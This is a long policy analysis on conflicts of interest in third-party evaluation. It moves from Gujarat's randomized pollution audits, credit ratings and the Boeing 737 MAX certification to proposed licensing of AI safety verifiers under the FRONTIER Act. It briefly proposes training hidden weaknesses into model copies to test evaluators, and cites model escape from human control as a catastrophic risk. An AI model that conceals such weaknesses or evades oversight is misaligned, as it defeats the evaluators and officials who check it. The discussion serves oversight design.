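Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative with the board in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants in a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and a modest profit.
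3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited the plants themselves.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

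Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants in the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions under both systems.

### Most of the false reports disappeared

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat checks. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. A reading in that range made a plant look compliant without attracting attention.

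Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them, so better auditors don't explain the change.

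Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system had average pollution readings 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research center the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%.

Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. So was the rise of less than three percentage points in the share of readings within the legal limits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the average difference. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

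Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because they faced the most serious consequences from an honest report. When the board found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or cut the plant's power more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

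### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Testing each change separately would have required a larger sample.

The parts also depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no repeat checks can keep the extra money and still skip the tests. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency attracts business even when somebody occasionally repeats the readings. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe.

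Two results suggest which parts of the new system mattered. Reported pollution in the new system declined during the first year, probably because plants were cleaning up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, with no such jump in the old system. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but it started for everyone in the new system at the same time, so the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed then. Inspection firms also seem to have become more accurate at plants in the old system after a surprise check on one of their clients there.

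The higher fee is a weaker explanation than its size suggests, because it was 21,000 rupees more than the average price under the old system, while an auditor who started doing all the work faced about 26,000 rupees in extra costs. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that auditors chosen and paid by their clients produced false reports, and that the package of reforms stopped most of those reports. It doesn't show how much of the problem came from how auditors were paid and how much from nobody checking their work.

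### From two cities to national rules

Gujarat adopted a statewide version in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can pick them, and plants again pay for the audits, but at a fixed price. A plant therefore can't reward a lenient auditor with a bigger fee or more work. J-PAL gives no results for the statewide system, and the original study lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits might shrink over time if, for example, the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

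India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also included random assignment in its national rules for environmental auditors that August. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails. This helps against a bribed auditor but not a bribed official. The rules also mention audits that a company assigns, and it isn't clear how these fit with random assignment.

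### How unsafe mortgages got the safest grade

In the years before 2008, banks bundled home loans into bonds called residential mortgage-backed securities, then bundled many of those bonds into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Rating agencies, chiefly Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), graded both on a scale with AAA at the top. The issuer (the company selling the securities) paid the agencies.

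Issuers could shop for ratings by showing a planned deal to several agencies, learning roughly how each would grade it and hiring the most generous. An agency that lost the deal earned little or nothing for its preliminary work. In a hypothetical $1 billion deal, one agency might rate $800 million of the bonds AAA and another only $760 million. By choosing the first agency, the issuer could sell another $40 million of bonds as the safest kind.

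Senate investigators found internal documents that described credit raters as "beholden" to the investment banks, which the raters called their "clients", according to the Center for Public Integrity. Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P* reports that analysts who lost lucrative business risked being fired.

Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007. The scale of the errors became clear in July 2007, when the two agencies began mass downgrades. They eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these securities to junk (below investment grade), according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

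Downgrades on this scale, so soon after the ratings, show that something was badly wrong with the original grades, even though a downgrade is not a default and a sound rating can become outdated. Customers couldn't have learned this from the agencies' past results, because a bad rater could have an excellent record until shortly before the crisis. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* also reports S&P's figures up to mid-September 2007, which put the default rate at 0.04% for mortgage-backed securities initially rated AAA.

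### Was payment to blame?

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that connect rating errors to the agencies' business interests. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged CDOs more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so the agency had people who could see at least some of the problems.

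Strobl and Xia studied companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, which is hard to explain by differences in skill alone. The study covers ratings of companies, so it is only indirect evidence about mortgage securities.

Other explanations also have support. The Senate subcommittee blamed inaccurate models and a lack of resources for rating and monitoring, as well as the pursuit of market share and pressure from banks (*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*). Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, listed weak oversight by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first among the causes (*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, 2010). A statute barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of the agencies' models. Senator Tom Coburn, the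 subcommittee's senior Republican, thought the agencies were "not up to the task" (*Statement of Senator Tom Coburn*, 2010).

Regulation also gave some investors a reason to want high ratings. Banks, insurers and pension funds often had to hold assets with investment-grade ratings, so an inflated rating let them buy bonds that paid more interest than other permitted investments. Making investors pay for ratings would not have removed that motive.

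These explanations overlap. An agency afraid of losing deals has little reason to spend money on a better model that would lower its grades. But issuers had paid for most ratings since the 1970s, and ratings of ordinary corporate bonds did not collapse in the same way. One important difference was that a few investment banks arranged a large share of the mortgage deals, so an agency that upset one of them could lose a whole series of fees. Most corporate borrowers needed ratings less often.

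### Reforms that left the client in charge

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which rating agencies would require payment up front. This made it more expensive for issuers to ask several agencies for a preview and pay only the most generous. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated, and required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules. Congress also considered having a public board assign the agencies, but issuers still choose and pay them. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues said they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

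The auditors of company accounts have had a stronger supervisor since 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. This nonprofit corporation decides who can audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors, but companies still choose and pay them. Most of the board's $362.1 million budget for 2026 comes from a compulsory fee on public companies (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026). Its political standing has weakened. The SEC, which appoints the board's members, cut that budget by 9.4%, and the board's chair left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair’s Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms*, 2025). Lawmakers dropped a proposal to dissolve the board that year, according to NYSSCPA, the New York accountants'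 society. In August 2026 the board planned to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). It is still active, and had created five specialist enforcement units by mid-November (Prickett, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*, 2026).

The six questions show how little the old system in Gujarat differed from credit rating:

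| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Mortgage ratings before 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Governments, through legal pollution limits | The same | Each rating agency |
| Who tests? | A private audit firm | A private audit firm; colleges repeat some readings | The rating agency |
| Who chooses the tester? | The plant | A random draw | The issuer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The issuer |
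| Who sees the results? | The plant and the pollution board | The same | Investors and the issuer |
| Who can act on them? | The pollution board | The same | Investors, and regulators that rely on ratings |

### When leniency pays

A paying client has so much influence because an evaluator who reports a bad finding risks losing the client's future fees. Suppose the client pays a fee *f* each year and would otherwise stay for *N* more years. If an honest report drives the client away with probability *q*, the evaluator loses *qNf* on average by reporting honestly.

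A lenient report keeps the client, but somebody may discover the leniency. If that happens with probability *p* and costs the evaluator a penalty *L*, leniency costs *pL* on average. The penalty can include fines, lost customers and damage to the evaluator's reputation. For an evaluator that cares only about money, leniency pays when:

*qNf* > *pL*

In a hypothetical example, a vendor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects five more years of work. An unfavorable report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship, so honest reporting would cost the vendor $5 million on average (0.5 × 5 × $2 million). If leniency has a 5% chance of being detected, the penalty must be at least $100 million ($5 million ÷ 0.05) to remove the financial incentive for it.

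That is more than Irregular announced raising from investors in 2025. A fine that large could bankrupt a vendor, and a vendor can't lose more than it has. Raising the chance of detection is more practical. If that chance were 20%, the share of readings that the colleges repeated in Gujarat, the break-even penalty would fall to $25 million. But some errors, such as wrongly reporting that a model can't help build a biological weapon, are much harder to catch. With a 0.5% chance of detection, the break-even penalty would be $1 billion.

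Random assignment reduces the left side of the rule to zero. If the client has no say in who gets the next job, the evaluator can't lose work by writing a bad report, so *q* is zero. Leniency then loses money on average if there is any penalty and any chance of detection. In the example, the break-even penalty falls from $100 million to zero.

Detection is still necessary. An assigned evaluator can take a bribe, and profits if it is larger than *pL*. If the penalty is $1 million and the chance of detection is 5%, any bribe over $50,000 is profitable. The evaluator can also save money by doing less work, as Gujarat's auditors did. If nobody checks, *p* is zero and the penalty has no effect. The rule therefore supports using random assignment and repeat checks together, as the experiment did.

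The rule ignores professional pride and the new clients that a reputation for leniency can attract, and it treats future fees as worth the same as money today. A reputation for honesty can also be profitable. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat charged higher prices even under the old system. They suggest that evaluators have better incentives in markets with only a few firms, where reputation matters more, but credit rating was such a market and reputation was not enough to keep ratings accurate.

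### Few developers and few evaluators

Random assignment is harder to use in AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only two organizations can competently test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, each will probably be assigned to the same developer again soon. A developer could also reward a lenient evaluator with other paid work, so *q* would stay above zero. Gujarat's auditors could sell other services too, but mostly to plants they weren't auditing, whereas an AI evaluator would often be selling to the same few companies it had to judge. Random assignment would solve only part of the problem unless the system also restricted those sales.

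The rule also accounts only for money. For METR, *f* is zero, but it could still lose access after an unfavorable report. Random assignment would help only if developers had to give access to the evaluator they were assigned.

Frequent reassignment would waste time, since an evaluator may need weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues expect the same problem with financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, so they suggest assigning each auditor to a client for more than a year. Longer assignments would also suit AI evaluators who work inside a company, as long as the developer couldn't renew or end the assignment.

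### No chimney to measure twice

Repeat checks are the hardest part to copy for AI. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later, testing for the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. AI evaluators have not agreed on an equivalent procedure. METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on one scoring choice, so a difference between two evaluators' results doesn't prove that either was lenient.

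Rerunning a sample of a vendor's test would still catch invented scores and careless mistakes, the main problems in Gujarat, but not a vendor that chose an easy test or stopped looking too soon. Those are the more likely problems in AI, where there is no public evidence that evaluators invent results as the auditors in Gujarat did.

Paying AI evaluators for matching a repeat check would also be risky. In Gujarat the repeat reading was close to the truth, but in red-teaming an evaluator may find a real weakness that the checker misses, and the better tester would then lose the bonus. Checkers can confirm a reported weakness by reproducing it, so they should concentrate on reports that found nothing.

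One way to check those reports is to plant something for the evaluator to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An institute could train a hidden weakness into a copy of an open-weight model and ask a vendor to test it. For closed models, the institute would need the developer's help, which would make the secret harder to keep. A vendor that missed an obvious flaw would have to explain why, even if nobody knew exactly how dangerous the original model was.

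Better reports also help only if someone can act on them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the board could cut off their electricity, while plants that faced little risk of a serious penalty barely changed. More honest AI evaluations would therefore probably have less effect in the United States and Britain, whose institutes have no power to impose penalties, than in the European Union.

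## Aircraft certification delegated to Boeing

An American manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that the design meets its safety rules. The FAA has a power that CAISI and AISI lack, but it lets manufacturers' own employees do most of the checking. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within about two years, killing all 346 people on board.

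### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, with permission from Congress. It has too few engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, and a manufacturer's specialists usually know a new system better than any official could. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for similar reasons.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, either manufacturers' employees or consultants, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a program that authorizes whole companies. Boeing could then choose and manage its own "authorized representatives", with little FAA involvement. Communication between these employees and the FAA's specialists, who had been getting too many questions, also went through Boeing's managers.

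The main account of this delegation is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff. About 45 FAA employees, only 24 of them engineers, oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing representatives, or more than 60 per engineer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

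In 2018, the year of the first crash, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to FAA data from the Transportation Department's inspector general that the committee cites. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). Much certification work concerns familiar, low-risk parts, so a high share isn't alarming in itself. Delegation was supposed to let the FAA's engineers concentrate on new or safety-critical designs.

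### How MCAS got through

Boeing gave the 737 MAX bigger engines to compete with Airbus. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose too high in some maneuvers. An aircraft in that position can stall, meaning its wings lose lift.

Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. An earlier version for an Air Force tanker used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

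In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing never told the FAA about the test, and no rule specifically required it to.

The following June, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because they feared that calling it a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative, who was supposed to act for the FAA, approved the plan. Boeing later told the committee that it had repeatedly identified MCAS to regulators by name and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the software, but argues that the FAA did not get a clear picture of what MCAS could do.

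MCAS also became much more powerful late in development. On March 30, 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let it work at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

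The inspector general's first report on the aircraft, a timeline of its certification (DOT OIG, 2020), found that FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard about the changes but the engineers responsible for certification had not, according to Courthouse News. Boeing had not updated the relevant certification plans, and the flight-test staff did not pass the news on.

At first, the FAA kept responsibility for approving two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated approval of it to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft two months later. The certification process produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the aircraft, none specifically about MCAS.

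### What investigators found

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after false readings triggered MCAS four times.

Boeing's representatives had noticed both weaknesses before certification. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. Their colleagues explained the concerns away or made only minor changes, and nobody told the FAA.

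The House committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, its secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities had said it believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. The panel also thought the FAA's engineers might not have been involved enough to judge whether the aircraft complied with the rules.

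In February 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The audit, DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, also concluded that it was "not clear" the FAA could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources.

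The House committee's senior Republicans read the 2020 timeline differently, saying in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement* that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed another look. The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash likewise found no violations, though it did find gaps in what Boeing had provided. This defense of the officials is reasonable, but it makes the process look worse, because an aircraft with a fatal flaw could be certified without anyone breaking the rules.

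### Capture by dependence

The House report describes no bribery, which people often associate with regulatory capture. Lobbying differs from bribery because the company only tries to persuade officials, who remain free to refuse. For example, Boeing argued that a modern system for alerting the crew to faults would be impractical and expensive on the 737 MAX. The FAA granted an exception, which may have been a bad decision, but it knew what it was giving up.

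Capture by dependence occurs when an authority no longer does enough technical work to check the people who do it. Nobody has to be dishonest. It can develop like this:

1. The authority delegates routine work to save its staff time.
2. Its staff get less practice and see fewer details of new designs.
3. They rely on the company to tell them which features are new or dangerous.
4. They delegate work they should have kept, and understand the next design even less.

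The FAA needed to understand MCAS to know that it shouldn't delegate the safety analyses. But it relied on Boeing's description of the system, which made delegating the analyses look like a sensible use of scarce engineers.

The evidence is strongest for the third and fourth steps. Investigators documented that the FAA had too few staff and was too little involved, but they didn't measure whether its engineers had become less skilled over the years. Deception also contributed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, specifically the group responsible for pilot training. A jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. The FAA would have been harder to mislead if it had examined the software itself.

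FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers, so hiring more engineers would not have solved every problem. A former colleague testified that an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the lithium batteries of Boeing's 787 in a steel container while the agency was certifying the aircraft. Managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who chose not to use one. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and required a container. On the 737 MAX, at least six FAA specialists refused to endorse a plan for approving rudder cables that debris from a failed engine could damage, and senior managers overruled them. In these cases the agency had the knowledge it needed, so the remedy is to protect experts who disagree with their managers.

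### The case for delegation

Commercial flying became very safe while the FAA was delegating most certification work. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, and the FAA's acting head counted 90 million flights over roughly that decade. If delegation routinely let dangerous designs through, more of those flights should have ended in accidents.

The record also reflects good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, and it leaves out both 737 MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines. It shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not that more FAA involvement would have made it less safe.

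A better argument is that the FAA cannot realistically replace Boeing's 1,500 representatives. It would have to compete with Boeing for the same engineers, who might then lose touch with the newest designs. The representatives also spotted the weaknesses in MCAS that later proved fatal, but they had no good way to report their concerns to the FAA and some reason to fear trying.

### The 2020 law and delegation since

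Congress kept delegation and changed its terms. The House Transportation Committee's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021) describes the resulting law as bipartisan. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, addressed several of the failures directly:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command and would be dangerous if it malfunctioned.
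- The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates findings on critical design features.
- The FAA must approve the representatives a company chooses.
- Representatives can talk directly to FAA staff, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties.

The six questions show how much changed without any change in who pays:

| | Individual designees before 2005 | 737 MAX certification | After the 2020 law |
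|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The FAA | The FAA | The FAA |
| Who tests? | The manufacturer, with checks by designees and the FAA | Boeing, with most checks by its own representatives | The same, with more FAA review of critical features |
| Who chooses the tester? | The FAA appoints designees | Boeing | Boeing, with FAA approval |
| Who pays? | The manufacturer | Boeing | The manufacturer |
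| Who sees the results? | The manufacturer and the designee's FAA contact | Boeing's managers, then the FAA | The same, but representatives can go straight to the FAA |
| Who can act on them? | The FAA | The FAA | The FAA |

Boeing's influence was hard to remove even under intense scrutiny. While the FAA was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the 2020 law found that Boeing managers could still retaliate against the company's representatives, for example through their pay, although a reorganization had reduced the opportunities to do so.

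A month earlier, a panel had blown off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing. This was a manufacturing failure, so it provides little evidence about delegated design approval, but it led the FAA to limit production and send in more inspectors. The FAA still renewed Boeing's authorization for delegated work for three years from June 2025.

The FAA had also taken back the final safety check on each finished aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of these checks, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This is a promising way to delegate because the FAA's inspectors stay in practice and can compare their findings with Boeing's.

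### A small office supervising large verifiers

Under some proposals, a small AI office would supervise private verifiers that employ far more testers than it does. CAISI, with less than a third of AISI's staff, could easily become as dependent on them as the FAA was on Boeing. Like the Weather Service's forecasters, its staff would need regular practice, and they should run a few tests of their own in areas that a verifier had called low-risk. They would also have to focus their checks on serious dangers. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA's overseers were often catching minor problems, such as paperwork errors, instead.

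The office would also need to hear from individual testers, whose concerns may not appear in a final report. A developer that changed a model after testing should have to tell both the verifier and the office, in case the change made the earlier results obsolete, as the MCAS redesign did. The duty to report should cover any alarming result, even one that breaks no specific rule, because Boeing could lawfully keep the ten-second test to itself.

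Boeing's representatives worked for the company whose aircraft they were checking, while a private AI verifier would be a separate business. Its testers would not depend on the developer for promotions, and the office could replace a bad verifier more easily than the FAA could replace Boeing's engineers. But outsiders know less about the product. The Boeing employee who asked about a single failed sensor knew how the software was supposed to work, and an outside tester might not learn enough about a model to ask a similar question.

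## Licensed private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act and state law

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set up a federal office to license private organizations that check AI developers. California and Connecticut have passed laws to create similar organizations, and Illinois will require yearly audits. These schemes are too new to have a track record, so the best evidence about them is their wording and the effects of similar rules in other industries.

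### Gillian Hadfield's regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies law and AI, calls the underlying idea regulatory markets. She developed it partly with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It works roughly like this:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they know how to achieve it.
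3. Every company in the industry has to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules.
4. The regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper or less intrusive methods.
5. The government watches the outcomes and takes away the license of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

Officials wouldn't have to master every technique or rewrite the law whenever the technology changed. The private regulators could also pay specialists more than a government office can.

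Driverless cars would suit this system because crashes are common enough to count. If the target were one injury per million miles, a state would soon notice a regulator whose clients' cars caused two injuries over that distance. AI catastrophes are too rare to compare regulators this way, so the government couldn't tell a regulator with clever, cheap methods from one that was merely lenient.

### Two sizes of developer

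Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four colleagues from both parties. They developed it from their broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill is H.R. 9925 (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Ripon Advance, 2026).

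The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the European threshold. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report when it released one, and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Bigger companies would also need outside checks, depending on their revenue and spending over the previous three years:

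| | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit |
| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | A yearly audit and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company falls into a class only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so one that spent $20 billion on a secret model and sold nothing would need no outside check. This gap is strange because the bill otherwise addresses the dangers of unreleased models.

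A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

### The yearly audit

A large developer has to publish a safety framework explaining how it looks for dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model and protects the model from theft. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework. Stein and colleagues would leave this sort of governance audit to private firms.

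The developer chooses the auditor and can pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer can't hire an auditor if either one has a "financial interest" in the other. This rule would stop Scale AI from auditing Meta, which owns almost half of Scale, and might stop Epoch AI from auditing a company whose shares Epoch holds.

The bill's list of definitions doesn't include "financial interest". If the term covers any sales contract, most experienced vendors would be ineligible. If it covers only ownership, Scale could audit a developer that buys training data from it. Under either reading, Scale could audit a developer it had no dealings with, even a direct rival of Meta.

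The auditor has access to whatever records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, although the developer can require the auditor to work on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A developer that breaks the rules, or its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. A violation lasting a month would therefore bring a fine of at most about $30 million, which a company earning billions could easily pay.

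The fines also give developers a reason to write a vague framework with few promises they could break. The yearly auditor can't do much about that because its main job is to check whether the company follows the framework, so someone else has to decide whether the framework is good enough.

### The licensed verifier

For very large developers, the verifier would be an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal license. Applicants would submit a plan describing their tests, their staff, any subcontractors and how they will keep up with new technology. They would also have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry as a whole. Scale AI would probably not meet the independence requirement. METR takes no money from developers, but it would have to persuade the office that large amounts of free computing don't compromise its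 independence. A small specialist such as SecureBio could work as a subcontractor under the same conflict-of-interest rules.

The process after licensing would go like this:

1. The developer "retains" a licensed IVO.
2. The IVO gets access, on request, to unredacted records, staff and systems. It examines models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
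4. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommendations.
5. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings that includes the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report to the developer and officials at the same time improves on current practice. A developer couldn't soften a report before officials saw it, which OpenAI's usual contracts allow. Officials suppressed CAISI's report, but they would find that harder here because the company has the duty to publish. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive the reports. The weak point is that the Under Secretary decides whether a developer has redacted too much.

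The IVO also has seven days to send a supplemental report if it decides that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, for example because the developer has changed the model. Boeing's late redesign of MCAS was that kind of change. But the IVO must first know about the change, and under the section on IVOs it gets information when it asks.

"Retain" means the developer picks its own IVO from the licensed ones. The section doesn't mention fees, but a company that retains an auditor normally pays the auditor. The section also doesn't limit a developer's freedom to switch to another IVO after a bad report, though the Under Secretary might be able to add a limit through the conflict-of-interest rules.

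### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

The IVO has to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as reducing the risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only certain causes, including a model helping to build a weapon or escaping human control.

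An IVO might estimate that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 50,000 people, which is an expected loss of 50 lives a year. The model could still pass if the developer makes a good case that it will save 100 lives a year by speeding up medical research. A second, equally honest IVO might put the chance at 1 in 100, which makes the expected loss 500 lives a year, and fail the same model.

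Some weighing of risk against benefit is unavoidable, because a rule that allowed no risk would ban every frontier model. But the definition doesn't set a maximum risk, and it lets a developer offset danger to strangers with benefits to its own customers. Hadfield's system relies on the government to decide what outcome it wants. Under the bill, the government would leave much of that decision to the IVOs, unless the Under Secretary's rules were much more precise than the bill itself.

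### Who has to act on a bad report?

The developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations, but the section on IVOs doesn't require it to follow them. A company could reply that it planned to change nothing, receive an opinion that this was inadequate, publish the report and still comply. It could, however, be fined for refusing access or missing a deadline. The Under Secretary is supposed to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those rules might close this gap.

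The government has much more power in an emergency. If an IVO decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and normally applies to modified versions of the model too.

The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. That allows the kind of political decision that seems to have produced the export directive against Anthropic in June. The bill would at least require a final order to include written findings and reasons, and to state the conditions for lifting it.

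The yearly audit and the IVO's assessment differ mainly in the standard and in who gets the results:

| | Yearly audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The developer, within federal minimum rules | The IVO, using methods the Under Secretary has approved |
| Who tests? | A private auditor | A licensed IVO and its subcontractors |
| Who chooses the tester? | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
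| Who pays? | The developer | Presumably the developer |
| Who sees the results? | The developer, then everyone, with redactions | The developer and the Under Secretary at once, then everyone, with redactions |
| Who can act on them? | The developer; federal and state attorneys general if it broke the rules | The same, plus the Commerce Secretary in an emergency |

### Can the threat of losing a license offset the pull of fees?

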